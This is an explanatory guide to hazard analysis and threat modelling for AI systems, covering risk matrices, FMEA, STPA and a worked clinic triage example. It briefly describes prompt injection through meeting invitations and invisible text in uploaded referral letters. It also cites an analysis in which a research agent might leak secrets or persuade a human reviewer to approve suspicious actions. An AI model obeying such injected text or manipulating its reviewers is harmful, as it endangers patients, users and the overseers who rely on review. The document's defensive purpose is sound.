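An assumption about attackers can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026. By December, two models had completed the simulated attack on a well-defended network, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. A company that had tested its network only against GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably have concluded that AI models couldn't break in, and that conclusion could now be wrong.

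Official assessments can change even faster. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of software flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise. On 1 December the agency went further, saying in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

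Analysts don't have to redo the whole threat model each time they update it. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. The parts of a threat model that describe assets and motives may therefore stay accurate longer than those that describe an attacker's money, time and number of attempts. Each assumed limit on these resources needs the date of its supporting evidence, because the document may have been signed off long after that evidence was gathered.

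### Scores and scenarios

Once analysts have set a limit, they must decide which remaining threats to deal with first. Multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score quickly produces a ranked list, but small differences in judgement can change the order.

Suppose one analyst scores a hijacked assistant 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity, and a copied model 2 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives 12 and 10, so the hijacking ranks first. If a colleague disagrees only about the likelihood of copying and gives it a 3, the copied model scores 15 and ranks first instead. The scores also look more exact than they are, because a likelihood of 4 needn't mean twice the probability of a 2. Microsoft stopped using an early scoring system called DREAD largely because different people gave the same threat different scores.

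Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, try to score attacks on machine learning more consistently. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system and one attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Software combines the answers with success rates from published research and ranks the attacks. The researchers tested the method on six applications and report that its results agreed closely with experts' analyses.

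The questionnaire makes owners consider how easily a particular attacker could reach the model, which is better than scoring an attack in the abstract. But someone still has to judge the severity of each outcome on a scale from zero to one. The published success rates can also be far too low if researchers tested only fixed attacks. Agreement with experts is weak evidence if the experts have the same blind spots.

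RAND's feasibility scores were defined much more carefully than most. Experts scored the chance that one operation could carry out an attack against an average technology company with basic security, then discussed their differences. They still disagreed more about tiers 4 and 5 than about less capable attackers. Scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers that organisations are most likely to consider excluding. When experts disagree, a team should record the range, because an average of 3 could hide a split between answers of 1 and 5.

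A scenario describes one attack from start to finish. For example, a former contractor whose account still works might ask the assistant for the price list and sell it to a competitor. Colleagues can check whether the company closes accounts on a contractor's last day, but they can't check a bare score of 12. However, scenarios take longer to write, dozens of them are hard to compare, and a vivid one can make an unlikely attack seem probable.

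Scores are good enough for sorting a long list, but the team should write a scenario for any threat that could cause severe harm and any attacker it wants to exclude. The scenario also makes clear what harm the organisation is accepting if its judgement is wrong.

### A record for an excluded attacker

The person who accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to pay for a better defence or close the service. If the engineers who built the assistant accept the risk, they are approving their own work. Customers may also bear some of the harm without having agreed to it, so the entry should include what could happen to them. The example below uses invented details for the company's assistant.

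| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Excluded attacker | A state-backed group that specifically targets the company, using unknown software flaws or a recruited employee |
| Still included | Criminals who use published tools or AI agents, and employees acting alone |
| Reason | The assistant holds little that such a group would want, and stopping the group would cost more than the service earns |
| Evidence | A file review on 16 November 2026 found no government or defence contracts. The company knows of no such attack on a similar business, but this is weak evidence because victims often don't notice or report them |
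| Remaining risk | The group could read 40,000 customers' names, addresses and orders, and change prices. The company might not notice for months |
| Accepted by | The managing director, on 1 December 2026, after reading a one-page scenario of the attack |
| Review | By 1 March 2027, or immediately if the company wins a government contract, gives the assistant more sensitive files, or learns that cheaper tools can carry out the same attack |

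## What a hazard analysis for one use should contain

A company can defend against every attacker on its list and still run a system that harms people. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees, but the agent's email telling colleagues about the change reveals details of the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and its calendar and email tools worked properly. A hazard analysis is meant to find problems like this before anyone uses the system.

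### The contents in order

| Part | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The components, people and organisations that the analysis covers | Separates what the team can change from what it has to accept |
| Intended use | The purpose, users and setting, with their limits | Tells readers when the analysis no longer applies |
| People affected | Users and anyone else the system could harm | Keeps the team from considering only its customers |
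| Losses | The outcomes these people want to avoid | Gives the team a reason for including each hazard |
| Hazards | Conditions of the system that can lead to a loss | Gives the team something it can prevent |
| Causes | The ways each hazard could arise, including mistakes, attacks and normal operation | Shows where a measure could work |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be in this use | Decides which hazards get attention first |
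| Likelihood | How often the hazard would arise, per user, day or year, with the evidence | Helps the team choose a response |
| Measures | Changes that remove the hazard, make it rarer or limit the harm | Reduces the risk |
| Requirements | Testable statements of what the system must or must not do | Tells engineers what to build and testers what to check |
| Remaining risk | The rating after the measures, and the person who accepts it | Makes somebody answerable for the decision |

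The order matters because most parts depend on earlier ones. Doshi and colleagues, for example, work out the losses from the list of people. The calendar's owner values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely news, so another loss is hearing about a change too late. A team that listed only the owner would miss the second loss.

A hazard analysis has to define the intended use before rating severity. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, where patients can't easily move away, and critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not recognise a warning. A team that copies a rating from one of these uses to another could be badly wrong, even though the robot is the same.

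### Khlaaf's risk matrix

Khlaaf adapts a hazard-rating method from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. The analyst assigns each hazard one of four severity classes.

| Class | Harm |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", or irreversible and significant environmental damage |
| 2, critical | Manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm, or a consequential error affecting many people |
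| 3, major | Injury to a few people, or a consequential error affecting them |
| 4, minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

The analyst then chooses a frequency class: frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) or improbable (E). The severity and frequency classes together form the Hazard Risk Index, so 2B means a critical hazard that will probably occur.

Khlaaf's template includes an entry for the skin cancer classifier mentioned earlier. The first two columns below reproduce it, with the wording slightly simplified.

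| Field | Khlaaf's entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ID | H1 | Lets other documents refer to the hazard |
| Hazard source | System design: model training | Shows which stage of the work to correct |
| Hazard description | The dataset does not properly identify or represent some groups | States the condition that can lead to harm |
| Trigger event | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin | States what turns the condition into harm |
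| Application | Human health | Sets the field in which to judge severity |
| Users and agents | End user | Shows who is involved |
| Vector | Training data | Names the part of the system that gives rise to the hazard |
| Protected characteristics | Race | Shows whether the harm falls mainly on one group |
| Assets | Data | Names the resource involved |
| Potential effects | The classifier is more likely to call a cancer benign or miss it | Gives the basis for the severity class |
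| Hazard Risk Index | 2B | Ranks the hazard against others |
| Recommended mitigations | Blank | Lists measures, which become safety requirements |
| Index after mitigation | Blank | Shows the remaining risk |

The analyst should specify whether the "end user" is a dermatologist or a worried person with a phone before choosing a frequency class, because a dermatologist might catch some of the cancers the system misses.

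To fill in the blank fields, a clinic might collect more images of darker skin and test the classifier separately on each skin tone. The resulting requirement could bar staff from using the classifier on any skin tone for which it misses more than a stated share of cancers. If the tests went well, the clinic might lower the frequency from B to C and rescore the hazard as 2C. The severity would stay at 2 because each missed cancer would do as much harm as before. Khlaaf wants assessors to keep adding measures, rescoring after each set, until no undesirable risk remains.

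The severity class is debatable. A missed skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in class 1, but class 2 also fits because the classifier could make consequential errors about many people. The importance of this choice depends on what each rating requires the clinic to do, which Khlaaf's template doesn't specify.

### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI analyzed Codex, a model that writes computer code, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They assigned a decision to every combination of severity and frequency.

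| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Management review |
| B | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Management review |
| C | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D | Undesirable | Undesirable | Management review | Acceptable |
| E | Management review | Management review | Management review | Acceptable |

If a risk is "unacceptable", the company must stop and fix the problem at once. Upper management decides whether to accept an "undesirable" risk, and a risk marked "management review" is acceptable once management has reviewed it. Under these rules, the clinic's choice of severity class would make no difference before it acted, because 1B and 2B are both unacceptable. The choice would matter afterwards, because the clinic's managers could accept a 2C, but a 1C would still be unacceptable.

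The researchers first tested what Codex could do and found that it could handle relationships between two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more. They used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was. They also considered whether the harm would fall mainly on one group, which an average can hide. Their sample entries include ratings before and after mitigation.

| Hazard | Before | Measures | After |
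|---|---|---|---|
| People use Codex to help build dangerous aerospace or weapons systems | 1E | Limits on the rate of requests and on generating helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that disadvantages some groups | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | 2C |
| Codex continues faulty code with more faults | 2B | Code-checking tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C |

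The first rescoring is hard to follow. A limit on requests might make a dangerous project slower or less likely to succeed, but it wouldn't make a finished weapon less deadly. Yet the severity fell from 1 to 3, while the frequency stayed the same. The change also had no effect on the decision, because both ratings call for management review. The other two hazards moved from "unacceptable" to a decision for upper management, an important change that the published entries give no figures to support.

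The first entry also shows that a rating can go out of date. The researchers chose "improbable" because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, and they warned that the risk might grow as the model improved. Coding models have since far exceeded that limit. If the frequency were now "occasional", the original 1E rating would become 1C, which is unacceptable.

Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing measures by the principle from British safety law that the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A team weighs the safety each measure would add against its cost. This is sensible, but the company usually pays for the measure while other people bear the risk, so someone other than the project's budget holder should check the team's assessment.

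### Failure modes and effects analysis

The matrix helps analysts rank hazards but not find them. One long-established way to find them is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, analysts ask how it could fail, what the effect and cause would be, and whether anyone would notice. They score severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D) from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to get a Risk Priority Number:

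$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

A failure with a severity score of 9 and other scores of 2 and 5 gets 90 when the scores are multiplied. A failure with a severity score of 3 and other scores of 6 and 5 also gets 90, although the first might cripple someone and the second might be a nuisance. Analysts who use these products should therefore look at the severity scores separately.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA to the preparation of training data for a text-to-image model and found 22 ways this process could fail. In one, a filter for removing non-English text also removes new English words used by particular social groups, so the model serves artists from those groups badly.

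Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI systems. Engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, but software fails systematically, because the same flaw produces the same error whenever the conditions recur. FMEA also concentrates on individual parts, so it can miss harm that arises from how they work together. In the calendar example, an analyst could check separately that the agent reads events, moves meetings and sends emails correctly, and find nothing wrong even if combining these functions causes harm.

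This objection is strong against the occurrence score but weaker against the questions. Rismani and colleagues found the language-filter problem by asking how a step might behave in unintended ways, a question that doesn't require a failure rate. An analyst who asked it about the calendar agent's emails might well have found the privacy leak.

### STPA, with the calendar agent as an example

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the harm. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), it assumes that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. This suits AI because an AI may operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out.

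The method has four steps. Doshi and colleagues use a simplified version for their calendar agent, and the example below extends it to the full method.

The first step is to list the losses and hazards. One loss is a leak of private information, and the hazard behind it is an email that contains details its recipient has no right to see. The other loss is people hearing too late about a change, and the hazard is that someone has the wrong time for a meeting. Stating the opposite of each hazard gives a constraint, such as "emails must not contain details of events to which the recipient was not invited".

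In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. The user directs the agent by adding events and approving changes. The agent directs the calendar by moving events and the email service by sending messages. The calendar returns a list of events to the agent, and the agent asks the user about the new time. The diagram shows a gap, because the user never sees the email before the agent sends it.

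In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are instructions that lead to a hazard in some situation. The analyst considers four possibilities for each instruction. The table shows these for "send an email about the change".

| Possibility | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the instruction | The agent moves the meeting but emails nobody |
| The instruction itself causes a hazard | The email mentions the clinic appointment |
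| The instruction comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent announces the new time, and then the calendar rejects the change |
| The instruction stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent emails three of the five people and stops |

The last step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The agent might mention the clinic because the calendar gives it the full details of every event, and because it treats an explanation as polite. In STPA terms, the second reason is a flaw in the agent's process model (its picture of the situation), which doesn't include what colleagues are allowed to know. In another scenario, someone sends a meeting invitation that instructs the agent to explain every change in detail.

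Each scenario leads to a possible safeguard. The calendar could hide the details of unrelated events from the agent and show only that the user is busy. A separate program could check each email before it goes out. Doshi and colleagues suggest labelling every piece of data, for example as "private", so that the program can block forbidden combinations of data and tool without relying on the agent's judgement. A checking tool quickly found leaks in a formal model of the calendar agent, but found none when these rules were added. The check covered only sequences of limited length in the model, and the rules protect data only if the labels are correct.

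Listing both losses also keeps the team from solving one problem by creating another. The most cautious rule that Doshi et al. consider would stop the agent from sending any email after it has read the calendar. This would protect the user's privacy, but the user's colleagues would turn up at the wrong time unless somebody else told them the right one.

### STPA applied to frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same scenario, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius treated the whole company, including its staff, as the system and analysed one of 18 hazards in detail.

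The analysis identified causes that the earlier sketch had not made explicit. Some were technical, such as a bug in a reset function and the lack of a check that the reset had worked. Others concerned people. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious, managers under pressure to finish a project might delay shutting the agent down, and security staff might lack the authority to overrule those managers.

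The last two causes are easy to miss in tests of a model, because they would exist however well the model and its monitors performed. They are plausible because they are familiar from ordinary workplaces. But Mylius notes that the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The analysis was also based on a published description, so nobody has checked it against a real company's practices.

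*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to handle changes in capability. One hazard it identifies is that safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. From this it derives a requirement to detect any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Such a requirement would have prompted OpenAI to revisit the "improbable" rating for Codex as its coding models improved.

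### Estimating likelihood for learned behaviour

The matrix needs a frequency for each hazard, and Khlaaf concedes that finding one is an open problem for AI. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't work out its failure rate from the design. They can measure failures in tests, but as the previous section showed, a test that finds no failures is weak evidence about rare ones.

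*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA avoids the problem by leaving out likelihood. Mylius defends this for frontier AI, arguing that data is sparse, the potential harm is severe, and expert judgement may be the best guide available. That argument is fair for events that have never happened, but less convincing for a clinic or a shop, which can count how often its system makes ordinary mistakes and needs some way to decide which of 50 hazards to deal with first.

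A team can often manage without a precise estimate by recording a range and checking whether the decision changes within it. Under the Codex rules, a critical hazard goes to upper management whether it is occasional (C) or remote (D), so further testing to separate the two would not change who decides. If the range is B to C, whether the company has to stop depends on which level is correct. The team should focus its testing on finding out, and treat the hazard as B until it has the results.

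### What comparisons of the methods show

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) is the most direct comparison, though it doesn't involve AI. In the experiment, 21 students looked for software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They worked in groups of seven, using STPA, FMEA and fault trees. A fault tree traces a harmful event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

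| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The three figures for the first measure add up to 100%, so they show how the groups' combined output was divided among the methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure "recall", but it doesn't show what share of all real requirements each method found, and all three could have missed the same important hazard. STPA also took longer, although its groups still produced about 10% more per minute than those using FMEA. Sessions lasted at most two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time. A longer list isn't always better, and with only nine group sessions and mostly inexperienced students, the study is modest evidence that STPA finds more.

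Rismani and colleagues used both STPA and FMEA on the same AI product and found problems with the data filters using each method. With STPA, they also found that the team responsible for ethical guidelines might send its filter requirements to the product team too late, which is a problem between teams rather than in a component. The same researcher led all the analyses, so what she learned from one method may have helped her with the other.

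The six analyses took 10 to 12 hours each, or 60 to 72 hours in total, in addition to workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts. That is a lot of work for a small company. Mylius replies that a team can begin with its worst losses and reuse much of the work, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and one of the two people who wrote the report on it also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so an independent trial on an AI product would be more persuasive.

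### Using language models to do some of the work

Language models can reduce the cost of an analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help apply STPA to an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the assistant, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost under $2. They said they wouldn't otherwise have anticipated that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

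A list of 1,159 hazards also takes work to sort. Some of the merged entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, describe a missing safety measure rather than a condition that could itself harm someone. Hong and colleagues say the analysis quickly became unmanageable without technical support, and that people still have to judge which entries matter.

Siddique collects other studies with mixed results. In one, 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Current models probably do better, but Siddique's main concern would remain, which is that people who read a model's analysis first may spend their time checking it and never consider what it left out. Siddique estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort.

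An easy remedy is for people to write their own list of hazards before they see the model's, and then ask the model what they missed. If the model also writes its list without seeing theirs, the team can use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many hazards both missed, as described earlier for threats.

The software that runs the model can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an analysis tool of this kind and finds that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, and that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors. A team that relies on such a tool should include it inside the system boundary.

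### Whether threats belong in the same analysis

Khlaaf argues that where the main concern is harm, a safety assessment can often include the threat model. Security specialists can look for attacks as part of the wider assessment and add them as causes of hazards. For the altered stop sign, the assessment would list the vandal's paint with mud and low sun as causes of the same hazard, with one severity rating and one team responsible for measures against all three. It would also reveal conflicts between security and safety. For example, a hospital's rule that locks accounts after three wrong passwords to stop intruders could also keep a nurse from a patient's records in an emergency.

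A separate security analysis is useful partly because frequency classes suit accidents better than attacks. An input that would almost never occur by accident might be rated E in a safety assessment, but A once somebody has a reason to send it. The two analyses also need different skills, and attackers' methods can change while the harm to patients or customers stays the same.

A hazard analysis can cover attacks that injure nobody, such as copying a model, because an analyst can list stolen property as a loss, as Mylius does. The argument that it would overlook such attacks is therefore weaker. Mylius treats threat modelling as a separate process that supplies hazards to STPA and uses STPA's results.

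Most organisations would probably do best with two linked documents, a hazard analysis and a threat model. The hazard analysis sets the severity and lists every cause. For each attack, it cites the threat model entry on who could carry it out and with what resources. In the calendar example, the threat model would record that anyone who can send the user an invitation can give the agent instructions. The hazard analysis would list both a hostile invitation and accidental disclosure by the agent as causes of the privacy leak. If the team rated the accident "remote" and the attack "probable", it should rate the hazard "probable" (level B), because a hazard is at least as likely as its most likely cause.

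## A worked hazard analysis: a booking assistant reused for symptom triage

Suppose a clinic uses a language-model assistant to book appointments. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Patients log in, type what they need, upload a referral letter if they have one, and get an appointment time. One entry in the assumption register is that an error causes, at worst, a missed appointment. Patients often describe their symptoms when they book, so the clinic decides to let the assistant also do triage, which means advising patients how urgently to seek care.

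### Which assumptions fail

| Register entry for booking | In the new use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An error costs at most a missed appointment | Someone having an asthma attack may wait two days for a doctor | Fails |
| A receptionist corrects wrong bookings the next morning | The patient acts on the advice within minutes | Fails |
| Patients get the same choice of times whatever language they write in | The advice may vary with the language | Unknown |
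| An uploaded letter only supplies a name, a department and a date | Text in the letter can influence the advice | Fails |
| Nobody gains by misleading the assistant | A higher urgency rating gets an earlier appointment | Fails |
| Only registered patients can log in | Still true, but other people write the letters that patients upload | Holds, but excludes fewer attackers |

The first failure matters most because the clinic had relied on that entry to keep its original analysis short. With a missed appointment as the worst outcome, nobody needed to review the assistant's answers or test them in other languages. Two years of trouble-free booking provide no evidence about triage, because the assistant has never had to distinguish an asthma attack from a cold.

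### Six hazards and their first ratings

The clinic uses Khlaaf's severity classes and the decision rules from the Codex analysis. Khlaaf allows frequency classes to be either numbers or words. The clinic chooses numbers, and fixes them before calculating anything, because moving a limit afterwards could change the decision:

- A, frequent: more than ten times a year
- B, probable: one to ten times a year
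- C, occasional: once in one to five years
- D, remote: once in five to 50 years
- E, improbable: less than once in 50 years

| Hazard | How it could arise | Possible harm | First rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | The assistant tells a patient with an urgent condition to wait | Death or lasting disability | 1A |
| Poorer service in a second language | The assistant underrates a message in Spanish or in hesitant English | The same, concentrated on one group | 1B |
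| Needless emergency referrals | The assistant sends people with minor illnesses to hospital | Expense, worry and longer waits for others | 3A |
| Instructions hidden in an uploaded letter | Text that the patient can't see changes the urgency rating | Death, if the rating goes down | 1, with no frequency yet |
| A copied model | Someone uses a copy to find wording that wins priority, and shares it | Urgent patients lose appointments to others | 2B, by judgement |
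| Staff who stop checking | A nurse approves ratings without reading the conversations | Missed emergencies get past the review | 1B |

The last hazard is a cause of the first, but it has a separate row so that it gets its own owner and measures. Every rating that includes a frequency is "unacceptable" under the Codex rules, so the clinic can't switch on the new function as it stands.

### Missed emergencies, step by step

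The clinic expects 2,000 symptom conversations a month, of which 1%, or 20, concern urgent conditions. If the assistant misses 5% of those, it misses one a month.

The first safeguard is a fixed escalation rule. Ordinary program code shows the emergency number and alerts a nurse whenever a message mentions certain symptoms, whatever the model's rating. If the rule catches 80% of the assistant's misses, 0.2 a month remain. A nurse then reviews the other conversations and catches 95% of the remaining emergencies:

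$$20 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01 \text{ a month}$$

That is one missed emergency in about eight years, or an 11% chance of at least one in a given year. The calculation assumes that the rule and the nurse fail independently. The table also shows two ways their failures might be linked, which the next part explains.

| Safeguards | Missed per month | Average interval | Rating | Decision |
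|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | One month | 1A | Unacceptable |
| Rule | 0.2 | Five months | 1B | Unacceptable |
| Rule and nurse, independent | 0.01 | Eight years | 1D | Upper management decides |
| Rule and nurse, with a fifth of the remaining cases unrecognisable | 0.048 | 21 months | 1C | Unacceptable |
| Rule and nurse, with the assistant's rating misleading the nurse | 0.11 to 0.16 | Six to nine months | 1B | Unacceptable |

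The clinic counts every missed emergency as class 1, although some of these patients would recover or seek help anyway.

The 5% figure may be optimistic. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The tool underrated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, or 52%. At that rate, the clinic would still miss more than one emergency a year after both safeguards. But all 64 responses concerned only two conditions, so 52% isn't a reliable rate for emergencies in general. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) ran the same cases on other models, which caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies.

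Real messages are harder to triage than cases written for testing. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used 3,153 messages people had sent to an Indian maternal health service. On average, four leading models of the time labelled 16% of the emergencies written in English as non-emergencies and another 16% as too unclear to judge. Newer models may do better.

Studies of triage tools in real clinics don't settle the question. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four studies that met its criteria, and none tested generative AI. The tools gave between 2% and 17.2% of patients too low an urgency rating. These figures can't be compared with the clinic's 5%, because they are shares of all patients and the 5% is a share of urgent patients. One tool caught all ten emergencies it assessed, but a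 tool that misses a quarter of emergencies would also catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Catching more emergencies usually means more false alarms. In Yamin and colleagues' test, the models that caught 94% to 100% of emergencies also sent 12% to 28% of non-emergencies to hospital. At the clinic, those rates would mean roughly 240 to 550 needless referrals a month to catch about 20 emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found the same trade-off for psychiatric emergencies.

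Someone has to decide how many false alarms a caught emergency is worth. If missing an emergency is r times as bad as a needless referral, Yamin and colleagues show that the assistant should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

At r = 10, this threshold is about 9%. At r = 100, it is about 1%, the same as the share of the clinic's conversations that are urgent, so the assistant would refer a patient even if it knew nothing about them. If the clinic doesn't state a ratio, the model uses its default, which varied widely between models. With a stated ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals, but some other models followed the stated ratio only loosely.

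### Whether the safeguards fail together

The emergencies the assistant misses may be similar to one another. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, 28 of the 33 misses came from one asthma scenario, while the tool missed none of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, in 128 responses. A rule built from well-known warning signs would mostly catch emergencies that the assistant had already recognised. It might catch 80% of all emergencies but only 20% of those the assistant missed. That would leave 0.8 missed emergencies a month for the nurse to catch, and one every two years would still be missed after the nurse's review. The clinic therefore has to measure the rule on emergencies the assistant missed.

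The clinic also shouldn't replace the rule with one that escalates whenever the model is unsure. *ELICITED* (2026) found that some models make large triage errors with no drop in their stated confidence, although GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made such errors.

The nurse and the assistant may lack the same information. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, a study of real emergency department conversations, found that models often underestimated how urgent patients' cases were when the dialogue left out something important, such as why another doctor had referred them. A nurse who reads only the conversation wouldn't know either. If a fifth of the remaining emergencies can't be recognised from the conversation, the nurse misses 24% of them instead of 5% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05).

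The assistant's rating can also mislead the nurse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. If nurses did as badly, the clinic would miss an emergency every six to nine months.

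Reading mammograms is a different task from triage, and the experimenters made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a good product would have. But rare errors may be harder to catch. Only about one in 10,000 of the clinic's conversations would contain an emergency that both the assistant and the rule had missed, so a nurse would have little reason to doubt a "routine" label. Even without such a label, 95% is a hard target to meet. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients.

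The clinic can't test independence with live data in a reasonable time, because only about 12 such cases would reach the nurse in five years. It can instead write realistic test conversations and run them through the assistant and the rule until it has 100 emergencies that both missed and 100 that at least one caught. The clinic then removes the ratings and mixes all 200 into a practice queue of ordinary conversations.

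If the failures are independent, the nurse should catch about the same share of each group. Suppose the nurse catches 95% of the emergencies that the software caught but only 70% of those it missed. The clinic should then use 70% in its calculation, which gives one missed emergency every 17 months and a rating of 1C. Repeating the test with the software's ratings visible would show how much they influence the nurse.

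### Patients who write in a second language

Suppose three of the 20 urgent conversations each month come from patients writing in a second language. If the assistant misses 15% of these and 3.2% of the others, it still misses one a month in total. But about five of the emergencies it misses each year come from the second-language group, which is why the hazard starts at 1B.

None of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed recorded patients' language. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same symptoms in six languages, 30 times in each. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs but in none of the Hindi or Japanese runs, although it rated the severity at about 8 out of 10 in every language.

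Wong suggests that the model infers the patient's country from the language and follows that country's customs, and recommends specifying the patient's location. When Wong added that the patient was in the United States, the rates rose to between 40% and 97%, but the gap between languages also grew. Stating the location may therefore prevent some missed emergencies, though it doesn't ensure equal treatment. The experiment covered one model and one set of symptoms.

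People also write their own language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, as they did in 83% of the Hindi messages in Khullar and colleagues' data. With Nepali and the five Indian languages they tested, models scored up to 24 points worse on such messages than on those in the usual script. The best four models recognised almost the same share of emergencies in either script (65% and 67%), but they labelled more emergencies "insufficient information" when the messages were in Latin letters (19% instead of 12%). This label is fairly safe if the system then sends the message straight to a nurse, but dangerous if it only asks the patient to write again.

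The clinic can adapt a test from *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026). The test changes only one detail about a patient and counts how often the triage rating changes. Stating that the patient didn't speak English or needed an interpreter changed 5% of one model's ratings and 26% of another's. The clinic would also have to translate the messages and ask native speakers to check the translations.

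### Hidden instructions and copied models

A base rate is the number of past events divided by the number of opportunities. If the clinic had processed 5,000 letters without finding a hidden instruction, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of letters contain one. That estimate would apply only to letters like those in the past, when a letter could affect only a booking.

Once a letter can influence urgency, someone has a reason to write one that works. This could be prompt injection through a website that offers to improve referral letters and adds invisible text, so the patients who upload the letters may not know about it. A letter that works once can work for everyone who copies it:

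$$\text{affected conversations} = \text{uses per day} \times \text{days until someone notices}$$

At ten uses a day, the letter affects 210 conversations in the three weeks before anyone notices. The hazard would go from E to A even though the clinic had changed nothing.

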